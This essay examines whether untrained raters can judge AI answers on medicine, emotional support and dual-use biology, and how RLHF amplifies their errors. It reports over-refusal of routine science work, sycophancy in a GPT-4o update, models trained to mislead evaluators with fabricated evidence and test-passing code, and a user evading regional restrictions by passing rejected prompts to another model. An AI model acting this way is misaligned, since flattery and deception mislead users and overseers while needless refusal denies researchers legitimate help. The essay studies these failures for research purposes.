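# Can ordinary citizens judge AI responses that turn on specialist knowledge?

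## What is being judged, and what would count as judging it well?

Companies train and test AI chatbots partly with labels, which are recorded human judgments of a chatbot's responses. People score the responses, rank them, or call them acceptable or unacceptable. Much of this work falls to lay raters, people without specialist training who score responses alone, usually online and without any briefing. A lay panel is a group that stands in for a wider population and judges cases together or under a common procedure. Neither needs specialist knowledge to say whether an email sounds polite. But some cases are technically complex because the right verdict depends on facts that take training to check. Many of these are also value-laden, meaning that people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about what the AI should do.

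Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, asked 25 physicians and 12 language models whether to recommend holding a patient involuntarily in a psychiatric emergency. A hold protects the patient from harm but overrides the patient's wishes, and both groups divided sharply. In 24 of the study's 50 clinical dilemmas, neither option won over more than 70% of the physicians. The researchers wanted both recommendations in every case to be medically reasonable and needed physicians to check this. The reviewers rejected 60 of 110 candidate cases. So even establishing that a medical case comes down to values takes medical knowledge.

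In the biology case, a researcher asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to help draft a grant proposal for work that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and more dangerous. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, such research can help scientists develop vaccines, but someone could also misuse it to make the virus more harmful. Anthropic blocked the request and, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, told reporters that it had leaned towards too much caution in cases like this because of the possible consequences. The company later discovered that the researchers were using a third-party platform to get around regional restrictions and to pass rejected prompts on to another model, which a rater could not have known from the request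 alone.

Models can also be too cautious. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to answer a question about saponin, a compound that bursts the human cells in a patient's sample so that sequencing can pick out the microbes. Every other model in the comparison answered, and the molecular biologist who wrote the question gave two of the answers 85%. This looks like over-refusal, where a model refuses a request it should have answered, but recognizing that requires knowledge of the method.

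### Four judgments inside one verdict

A rater who calls a response good or bad in cases like these has answered four questions at once.

| Question | Psychiatric hold | Virus grant proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Is the content true? | Does the response describe the patient's condition and the options correctly? | Would the proposed changes to the virus do what the proposal claims? |
| What would follow from it? | How likely is harm if the patient goes home, and what harm does a forced stay do? | How far would the help speed up a vaccine, and how far would it help a misuser? |
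| How much does each outcome matter? | The patient's liberty against the patient's safety | A slower vaccine against a small chance of disaster |
| Is the tone right? | Does the response treat the patient with respect? | Does a refusal treat an honest scientist as a suspect? |

Truth and consequences are matters of fact, though consequences often have to be forecast, and specialists are unsure about them too. Weighing outcomes is different. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's essay on the public rulebook for its models, contrasts mathematics, where intelligence can often stand in for detailed rules, with situations that have "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". On this view, greater intelligence does not settle which trade-off to make. A physician knows better than a lay rater how often discharged patients come to harm, but it is much less clear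 that the physician knows better how much liberty is worth giving up to avoid that risk.

Ordinary readers seem well placed to judge tone, since they are the audience and can say whether a response sounds cold, but tone also affects their judgment of truth. The 2026 text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists, among the common errors in preference data, raters who prefer a fluent wrong answer and raters who find longer answers more helpful. It recommends fact-checking and expert labels against the first error. It also distinguishes such errors from real differences of taste, as when one user wants detail that another finds wordy. A single score does not show this distinction. If a rater gives the chikungunya refusal two points out of five, she may think the research harmless, think the vaccine worth the danger, or just find the refusal rude, and the developer cannot tell which from the score.

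### How a label reaches the model

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see a prompt with two or more responses and rank them. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and it becomes a learned grader that can score responses no person has read. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the grader assigns each response a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

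$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Finally, the chatbot writes many responses, the grader scores them, and each update makes the chatbot more likely to write the kinds of responses that scored higher. Some developers also use a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a person or a model checks the response against. Developers also use labels as answer keys when testing models, and a wrong label can make the worse model look better.

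Raters' mistakes matter far more in chatbot training than in an opinion poll. Suppose seven raters in ten prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. A poll would report the 70% and leave readers to interpret it. The grader turns the same split into a score gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, in favour of the wrong answer. With enough training towards higher scores, the chatbot gives the wrong answer to nearly every user who asks, and the winning style spreads to questions that nobody rated. Raters' independent mistakes partly cancel out, but shared ones, such as a common weakness for confident prose, do not.

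According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), reward models tend to memorise errors in the labels, and the reinforcement learning that follows amplifies them. The paper also notes that the labels are noisiest on complex or ambiguous prompts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines one shared bias, a preference for responses that agree with the user. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises that paper's result, the chatbot becomes more or less agreeable depending on whether the reward model gives higher scores to the agreeable responses among those the chatbot already tends to write.

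In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that several changes together had weakened the main signal that held flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' response, a decision it later described as wrong. The episode is imperfect evidence about lay raters, because ChatGPT users were rating answers to their own questions, not judging cases for a developer. But it does show that popular approval can differ from sound judgment in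 a real training process.

The problem is worse when millions of people ask the same chatbot, because they will mostly hear one view where several doctors might have given different ones. When Chandak and colleagues put each dilemma to each model ten times, 11 of the 12 models typically gave the same recommendation every time, including on cases that split the physicians.

### Three standards for a good label

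One way to check a lay label is to ask whether specialists would label the same response the same way. This is the natural standard for truth and for consequences, as far as anyone can foresee them, but it works badly for judging how to weigh outcomes against each other. In the 24 dilemmas that divided the physicians, a lay rater would agree with many of the physicians and disagree with others whichever option she chose, so disagreeing with some would not show that she had made a mistake.

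Another standard is agreement with what the same people would say if they knew the relevant facts, had heard the main arguments and had time to think. It corrects errors of fact but still leaves the public to weigh the arguments, so it appeals to people who design citizens' juries (small groups of citizens who hear witnesses over several sessions before they decide). But nobody can observe what uninformed people would say if they were informed. Someone has to brief a group, let it deliberate and see what it concludes, and the briefing may push its members toward a view as well as inform them.

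A label can also be good because it fairly records what the public values, whatever specialists think of it. Meeting this standard depends on who got to answer, whether the question let them express the value at stake, and whether the final tally kept their disagreements. Most alignment research meets it loosely at best. The review *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that 79% of the papers it covered neither defined nor described "values", while 90% treated values as measurable, most often through people's preferences. But a preference between two responses mixes all four judgments. Someone who picks the more cautious of two medical answers may value safety or may have believed a false claim in the other answer.

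The three standards can give different results for the same label. Imagine a rater who approves of letting the psychiatric patient go because she wrongly believes that a hold would last for months. Many physicians would also let the patient go, so her label agrees with theirs. But she would change her mind if she learned how long a hold lasts, so the label fails the informed standard. It also misrepresents her values, because she would trade a few days of the patient's liberty for safety.

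### What OpenAI's public surveys measured

Two linked projects by OpenAI are among the clearest attempts to collect such labels from the public. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) surveyed over 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and about a third of them in the United States. Each person saw between five and twenty prompts on which the ideal behaviour is open to dispute, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's rulebook. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

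That 80% does not fit any of the three standards. It measures agreement with OpenAI's document as one model reads it, and OpenAI acknowledged that earlier training on human preference data had probably coloured the model's reading. The gap over pseudoscience reflects a partly factual dispute, because how firmly a chatbot should criticise a claim depends on how wrong the claim is. The overall figure does not distinguish a participant who wanted more room for heterodox opinion from one who believed the claim. OpenAI also noted that people had judged each case in isolation, without weighing, for example, permission for erotica against children's safety. It called for methods that give participants more context and more time to deliberate, which is in effect the informed standard, and the survey did not try to meet it.

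*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from the same collection effort, partly separates the reasons behind a ranking. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries rated possible criteria for a response from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, 986 prompts and some 15,000 rubric items remained. The full version keeps items that contradict one another, while a core version reduces the items to at most four compatible ones per prompt. The researchers acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the participant pool.

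The scoring rule for the full version deserves a look. Each item that a response satisfies adds

$$\bar{r}_i \times n_i^{1/4},$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the item's average rating and $n_i$ the number of people who rated it. The fourth root makes extra raters count for little: an item that sixteen people rated carries only twice the weight of an item with the same average from a single person. Since nobody else saw the criteria that a participant wrote in, each of those has exactly one rater. One person's strong demand can therefore go a long way, which helps minority views survive and also lets in a single person's error.

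To test the scores, the researchers had 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank fresh responses to 140 of the prompts. Individual raters preferred the higher-scored response a little over 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three pairs in four. So the rubrics generalize to new people and new responses, modestly for any one person and rather better for the group. This is evidence for the fair-record standard, within the limits of an opt-in sample. The test did not check whether the preferred responses were true, and Hitzig and colleagues warn against reading the scores as an objective measure of quality.

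One of their examples shows the limits of what lay people can contribute. The prompt asks whether universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help the US economy. Participants wanted arguments on both sides, backed by data from real pilots, academic studies and statistics from other countries with similar schemes. One criterion would have the model stay neutral unless the evidence was overwhelming. People can make these sensible demands without knowing any economics, but they need some to check whether a response has met them. A grader can see that an answer cites a pilot scheme, but needs to know the literature to judge whether the pilot took place, whether the figures are right, and whether results from a small trial are a good guide to a national programme. The neutrality criterion is harder still to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as overwhelming. An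 answer with invented citations could be marked as meeting the demand for evidence, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that training a model to maximise the score risks producing checklist-style responses that satisfy items only superficially.

Makers of test sets in medicine and biosecurity have mostly relied on specialists for labels. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, uses criteria written by physicians, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries were involved. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists with PhDs write 542 biology prompts and agree on every one. Specialists can check a citation, whereas the basic-income raters could only ask for one. But when specialists also decide how cautious a response should be, their labels reflect how they weigh the outcomes as well as what they know.

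## Can lay people tell sound medical advice from unsound?

Medicine is a good field for testing lay raters because physicians can mark each answer for accuracy, and researchers can then check whether untrained readers tell the accurate answers from the inaccurate ones. Several teams have done this, but nearly all had lay people read alone, with no briefing and nobody to consult. Their findings therefore apply to online raters and don't show how a panel would do after hearing evidence.

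### Answers that physicians had marked

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran the most direct test in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025). They collected 150 patient questions and the doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer the public, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated each AI answer as accurate (3 points), maybe accurate (2) or inaccurate (1). Answers with at least 10 of the 12 points counted as high accuracy, and the other 44% as low. The researchers chose 30 AI answers of each kind, added 30 by doctors, and ran three experiments with about 100 online participants each. Each participant read ten randomly chosen question-and-answer pairs.

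In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for the doctors' answers, 53% for the accurate AI answers and 50% for the inaccurate ones, which is about chance. They were fairly confident in their guesses, and no less so when they were wrong. For the inaccurate AI answers, their average confidence was 4.02 out of 5 after a wrong guess and 3.94 after a right one.

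In the second experiment, participants rated the answers without knowing their source. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 5, except for validity, which was a yes-or-no question.

| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Found it trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
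| Understood it | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would go on to seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers as valid. They rated their willingness to follow these answers at 3.85, slightly higher than for a doctor's answers, but willingness did not differ significantly among the three kinds of answer (p = 0.094). This suggests that people would act on doubtful advice about as readily as on a doctor's. However, participants were only imagining themselves as the patient, and someone with real symptoms might be more careful or more desperate.

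Lay readers rated the accurate AI answers above the inaccurate ones on validity, trust and completeness, and were a little more willing to follow them. But the differences were small, and in the main text Shekar and colleagues report statistical tests comparing the AI answers only with the doctors' answers, so it is unclear how much of the difference between accurate and inaccurate AI answers is due to chance.

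The physicians' labels were also probably somewhat harsh, so lay readers may have missed a smaller difference than the headline implies. An answer that one physician called accurate and three called "maybe" scored 9 points and was put in the low group, so some of the "inaccurate" answers were doubtful rather than false. The physicians who set the labels knew that an AI had written the answers. When three of them later marked the doctors' replies, they rated the AI answers significantly lower on accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference.

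In one of the study's examples, a HealthTap user asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no. The usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube, and lung reduction surgery is an elective procedure that does not treat an acute problem. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might improve the condition but that this was not guaranteed. To someone who has never heard of the condition, GPT-3's answer looks calm and suitably cautious, and nothing in its wording shows that it is wrong.

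GPT-3 is old, and current models make far fewer obvious errors. Shekar and colleagues expect lay people to keep struggling to tell sound advice from unsound, since newer models can still produce convincing false answers. That seems right, though their data cannot confirm it. If anything, the errors that remain in a better model should be harder for an untrained reader to spot.

### What the scores respond to

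*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) is a much smaller study of newer models. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered the same 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
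|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Lay people's trust ratings put the models in the same order as physicians' accuracy ratings, but the spread was only 0.15 points, compared with 0.54 for the physicians. Lay people's ratings differed much more between models on actionability, meaning whether an answer gave them steps they could take.

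Lay ratings of actionability closely follow the physicians' ranking of the models, but they cannot replace an expert's verdict on individual answers. Within each model's 30 answers, the correlation between lay actionability and physician-rated accuracy was −0.19 for ChatGPT, 0.11 for Claude and zero for Gemini. Lay people could tell that one model tended to be more practical, but not which of its answers were accurate. Training labels are supposed to provide that information.

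Lay people's trust had little correlation with physicians' ratings of accuracy for ChatGPT (0.03) and Claude (0.12). The correlation was stronger for Gemini (0.47), so lay people can sometimes recognize more accurate answers. For ChatGPT, lay people tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate (−0.37). All these correlations are rough, since they come from ten lay raters, whose average age was about 25, and 30 answers per model.

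Fluency and length can lead lay people to trust an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) adds assertiveness and flattery, citing earlier studies of human evaluators. Length cannot explain the preference for AI in the GPT-3 experiments, because the doctors' answers averaged 47 words and the AI answers 40 to 44. Standard readability scores did not differ significantly either, yet participants said they understood the AI answers better. Some of the doctors' replies were choppy, abbreviated and full of typing errors, which readers notice but readability formulas don't measure.

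Lay people who cannot check a medical claim have to judge it by what they can see, such as how clear and confident the writing is. This is reasonable with human writers, because a person who explains a drug interaction clearly and confidently usually knows about it. These signs are much less informative in a language model's answer, because the model writes clear, confident prose whether or not the content is right.

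The stated source of an answer could also affect how much participants trusted it. In the third GPT-3 experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI system, or a doctor with AI help, regardless of the actual source. Accurate AI answers earned significantly more trust under the doctor label. Inaccurate ones did not (p = 0.49), which may be another weak sign that readers sensed a difference in quality. The labels changed little on most other questions.

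### Emotional support

Advice about feelings seems easier for lay people to judge, since they have all given and received it. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with replies that GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, wrote to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist.

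The researchers coded the replies for nine behaviours in three groups: soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to look at the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the person's account of who or what is to blame). If someone writes that her sister missed her birthday out of spite, a reply can comfort her without agreeing that spite was the reason. Across roughly 9,000 replies, the friend and therapist styles were both more soothing than the default. Friend-style replies endorsed more and reframed less, while therapist-style replies did the reverse.

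Two clinically trained raters coded 60 of the replies. 94 American adults, recruited online, rated a set that included those 60, with about three lay ratings per reply. The trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the lay raters identified 18 of them (60%). Where the trained raters agreed that a kind of endorsement was absent, the lay majority also marked it absent 86% of the time. With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters' judgments are also an uncertain standard, because the two agreed only moderately with each other about endorsement.

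Suppose that 300 of 1,000 replies contain some endorsement. If a lay majority detects 60% of these and correctly passes 86% of the rest, it will catch 180, miss 120 and wrongly flag 98 others. It will pass 722 replies as clean, but about one in six of those will contain endorsement. A developer could use the majority's judgments as a rough filter but not as a safety check.

Individual lay raters were much less dependable than the majority. Inter-rater reliability measures how closely raters agree when scoring the same item, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. For single lay raters it was 0.29 on soothing, 0.27 on reframing and 0.08 on endorsing. Averaging the lay scores helped. The average lay score for endorsing agreed with the average expert score at 0.41, about as well as the two experts agreed with each other (0.40), but this comparison favors the lay group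 because averages are less noisy than single ratings. Some of the unreliability in lay ratings is therefore noise, which more raters can reduce.

Lay raters scored the replies for helpfulness from 0 to 4, giving the friend 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the default 2.73. Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat the friend and therapist as equivalent if their scores were within half a point, a generous margin. The two styles also did not differ greatly, as the friend agreed with the user's reading of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist. Some raters may have noticed the agreement and liked it, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that it is sometimes deserved, for instance when the user has been treated unfairly. The scores do not prove that raters missed the agreement, but they do show that a developer who collects only helpfulness ratings will learn almost nothing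 about it.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found a related pattern in replies to people who had shared a personal problem. Three communication experts, online crowd workers and several AI models answered 21 questions about the replies across 200 conversations, such as whether the reply validated the person's emotions. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The typical kappa was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the experts and the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd workers.

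Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts did on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter remarked that everyone wishes things were different. The experts judged this dismissive because it treats a particular hurt as something everyone feels. One crowd worker agreed, but another marked it as validating the person's emotions, a third as showing understanding and a fourth as encouraging the person to say more. In that set of conversations, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the replies that the experts found dismissive. The experts never disagreed with each other in this way. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers rate supporters on whether they seem to mean well.

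### Where lay people have the advantage

The crowd's ratings matched support-seekers' own reports of how understood or cared for they felt more closely than the experts' ratings did. On six measures of this kind, available for some of the conversations, the typical kappa was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Neither figure is high, and Kumar and colleagues warn that both support-seekers and crowd workers may score generously out of politeness, which would make them look more alike than they are. Still, this evidence gives no reason to prefer experts for judging whether a reply made someone feel heard.

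A physician can say whether an explanation of blood pressure is correct, but she is badly placed to judge whether a patient will follow it, because she already understands the subject. In the AskDocs study, lay people distinguished the models by how easy their answers were to understand and whether they gave the reader something to do. They ranked Gemini clearest, although the physicians thought it least complete. The two groups were measuring different things, so the lay ranking was not an error, and a good answer needs to be both clear and complete.

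It is harder to say whether lay people can judge if a reply is respectful. Readers know whether a reply offends them, and the person who asked for help is the best judge of whether she felt respected. But a third party who reads the exchange later may let a dismissive remark pass, as the crowd workers did. A lay rater's warmth score is reasonable evidence of how a reply will come across, but weaker evidence that it treats the person well.

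### What happens when people use the advice

Unlike a rater, who only has to judge an answer, a patient has to get one by describing the problem and then decide what to do with it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people manage these steps. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a sudden, very severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

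When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

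In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out relevant details. The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, and many participants who saw the right condition left it out of their final answer. Two participants described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

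In the trial, the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those suggestions were right. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were right. Participants picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance, even though they could ask follow-up questions. One explained the choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

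The models date from 2024, and today's are far stronger, so a current chatbot might well ask for the missing details and make fewer bad suggestions. Bean and colleagues could not tell whether such gains would carry over to real users. Their result is also a reason not to rely on experts alone. A physician who reads the transcript of a good answer can certify that it is correct, but only ordinary people can show whether they can get that answer and act on it. Here a developer learns more by watching what lay people do with advice than by asking what they think of it.

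### Why more raters may not help

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to collect several labels for each answer and go with the majority. Whether this works depends on how often each rater is right, and on whether the raters go wrong independently. If each of 11 raters is right with probability $p$, and nobody's mistake makes another's more likely, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{11-k}.$$

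If 11 raters judge independently and each is right with probability $p = 0.6$, their majority vote is right about 75% of the time, so the group is more accurate than any one of them. At $p = 0.4$ the majority is right about 25% of the time, which is less accurate than a single rater. Adding raters strengthens both effects, and with 101 raters the figures are about 98% and 2%.

In the GPT-3 experiments, only 13% of lay verdicts on the low-accuracy answers were "not valid", so the raters were right about these answers well under half the time. If that rate applied to every such answer and the raters erred independently, a majority vote of 11 raters would reject only about one in 800. Some answers must have been more obviously bad than others, and a majority would catch more of those. But a developer could not make this set of labels reliable by paying for more of them.

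The assumption that raters err independently is more doubtful. Suppose each rater is right 75% of the time on three-quarters of the questions. On the remaining quarter, a wrong answer is so well written that each rater is right only 15% of the time. Raters are then right 60% of the time on average.

| | One rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right on every question | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
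| 60% right on average, with a quarter of questions traps | 60% | 65% | 72% | 75% |

With three raters, nobody would notice the difference. With 101, the group facing traps scores 75%, because it gets every ordinary question right and every trap wrong. Adding more raters doesn't raise that score, because the same polished answers mislead them too.

The developer also cannot find the traps by looking for disagreement among raters. About 85% of raters agree on the wrong verdict on a trap, compared with about 75% who agree on the right verdict on an ordinary question, so the worst labels look the most certain.

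The evidence on empathy suggests that lay raters tend to err in the same direction. Crowd workers gave higher ratings than experts on nearly every question, and Kumar and colleagues found that averaging several workers' ratings did not close the gap. Training did not close it either. The workers who rated one set of conversations had received an hour of instruction, and they still fell short of the experts on a question as simple as whether the reply tried to explore the person's feelings. The emotional-support study is a partial exception, because averaging did recover some agreement with experts. Extra raters are worth paying for when people are inconsistent, as they may be about clarity, but much less so when the answer itself misleads them.

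### When a model trains on the verdicts

Wen and colleagues gave an early demonstration of how training can amplify raters' mistakes. They trained small models to write programs and to answer questions about long passages, and had people judge their output before and after RLHF. For the passages, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators for this task were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes per question and earned more for correct decisions.

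Training made the models more convincing without making them noticeably more correct. When the grader used in training had itself been trained on people's judgments of such arguments, the evaluators' error rate on the passages rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% after. The trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence more persuasively, and its arguments were more coherent. The evaluators on the programming task were students with experience in Python, and their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests they tried.

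Majority voting widens the gap between the passage figures. If evaluators' errors are independent and each evaluator is right 57.1% of the time, a majority vote of 11 evaluators is right about 69% of the time. If each is right 41.5% of the time, the majority is right only about 28% of the time.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticised these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026). They went through the code and found that the automatic grader in the passage experiments received only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Without the passage, it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training received passages cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question, so it could learn to be persuasive but not to be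 right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the passage experiments with the full text, a newer model and a prompt that let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour disappeared. It did not return when they cut the text again but kept their other changes, so the original effect depended on more than the missing text. They did not rerun the human evaluations or the experiment behind the rise from 42.9% to 58.5%, though the grader there was also missing text. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the passage from the grader on purpose, to imitate people who lack the time to check a long document.

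The critics make the stronger case about ordinary training, because a developer whose grader can check the facts has little reason to expect what Wen and colleagues saw. But a lay person rating medical advice is in much the same position as the grader without the passage. She sees the question and a well-argued answer, but she has not read the research that would show whether the answer is right. For technically complex cases, the flaw in the experiment therefore resembles the conditions developers would create by training on lay ratings. Nobody in this exchange ran the experiment with real lay ratings of medical answers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

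*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues (2024) of human preference data collected by Anthropic, which found that raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training AI systems to satisfy models of these preferences sometimes made their answers less truthful. The same paper cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models complied with illogical medical requests 100% of the time in the worst case, though this does not show that lay raters' approval caused the compliance.

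## Can lay people judge whether a dual-use science request should be refused?

A dual-use request is a request for knowledge that serves legitimate research but could also be misused. In medicine, lay raters go wrong mainly because a bad answer can read well. In biology, the wording of the request can also mislead them. People who develop vaccines, antidotes and diagnostic tests have to write about viruses and toxins, so alarming words are common in routine work, and someone who wants to cause harm can leave those words out.

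*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin et al., 2026) gives an example of each. One user names a snake venom toxin and asks an AI agent to design small proteins that bind to it. The request sounds sinister, but it resembles the work done to develop antivenom. Another user asks for standard advice on producing and purifying a protein and mentions nothing dangerous, but a biologist who analysed the sequence in the attached file would realise that the protein is a toxin. A rater who judged only the wording would refuse the first request and help with the second.

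Lack of training is only part of the lay rater's difficulty. If the rating page shows only the text of the request and omits the file that came with it, even a specialist would miss the hazard. If the page includes the file, the lay rater sees a long string of letters that only a specialist could analyse.

### What judging by wording produces

Fourteen specialists wrote the 107 tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 that resemble real research but hide a hazard that an agent can find only by working through the data. Wintermute and colleagues then tested 16 configurations, each a model paired with software that lets it open files and use tools.

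The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly all of them refused routine work more often than hazardous work, so their refusals were worse than useless for telling the two apart. The gap also widened as the biosafety level rose from 1 to 3. (Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4 and rank how strictly a laboratory must contain what it handles.)

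Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the surface text of the request triggered both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone doesn't establish that, because a developer that is nervous about biology in general would refuse more of everything, whatever its system based refusals on. Better evidence is that most refusals came from safety filters that block a request before the model can reason about it. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%.

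These results come from tests on models, not lay people. They show what happens when a system judges by surface wording, as an untrained rater would have to if she had nothing else to go on. Whether lay raters would behave this way is a guess, with some support from research on hate speech. According to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), crowd workers without proper training are more prone to spotting keywords, and so may label more posts as hate speech than experts do. Those workers could understand the posts, whereas a lay rater reading a protein-design request may recognise only the frightening words.

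Asking judges whether a request is dangerous may make them more suspicious. In a second version of the test, the agents had to say whether each task should go ahead, without doing it, which is also the position of a lay rater asked "should the AI refuse this?" In one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself rejected 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filters blocked. GPT-5.5 and Grok, xAI's model, caught slightly more of the concealed hazards, 14.5% to 19.6%, up from 13% when they were simply given the request. Wintermute and colleagues call these figures preliminary because the filters blocked so many tasks that few real decisions remained.

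Honest requests far outnumber malicious ones, so mistakes about routine work add up quickly. If 10 in every 10,000 biology requests conceal a hazard, a reviewer who refuses 40% of the honest requests and 20% of the hazardous ones would turn away 3,996 honest requests and stop two hazardous ones. Those refusal rates are within the range of the models' results.

### Where the right answers come from

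A developer needs a correct answer to judge whether a lay rater is wrong about a request. Specialists have produced such answers in several ways, and these methods sometimes give different results.

For each routine task, Wintermute and colleagues cite a published study in which it would have been relevant, so a model that refuses the task is stricter than the journals were. Wintermute and colleagues add that a cautious developer could still reasonably refuse some of these tasks.

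For BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues relied on consensus among their 15 specialists, reached over three rounds of review. They sorted the prompts by who may have the answer:

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: the most dangerous knowledge | 249 | Nobody, apart from vetted people who test the safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers with institutional oversight |
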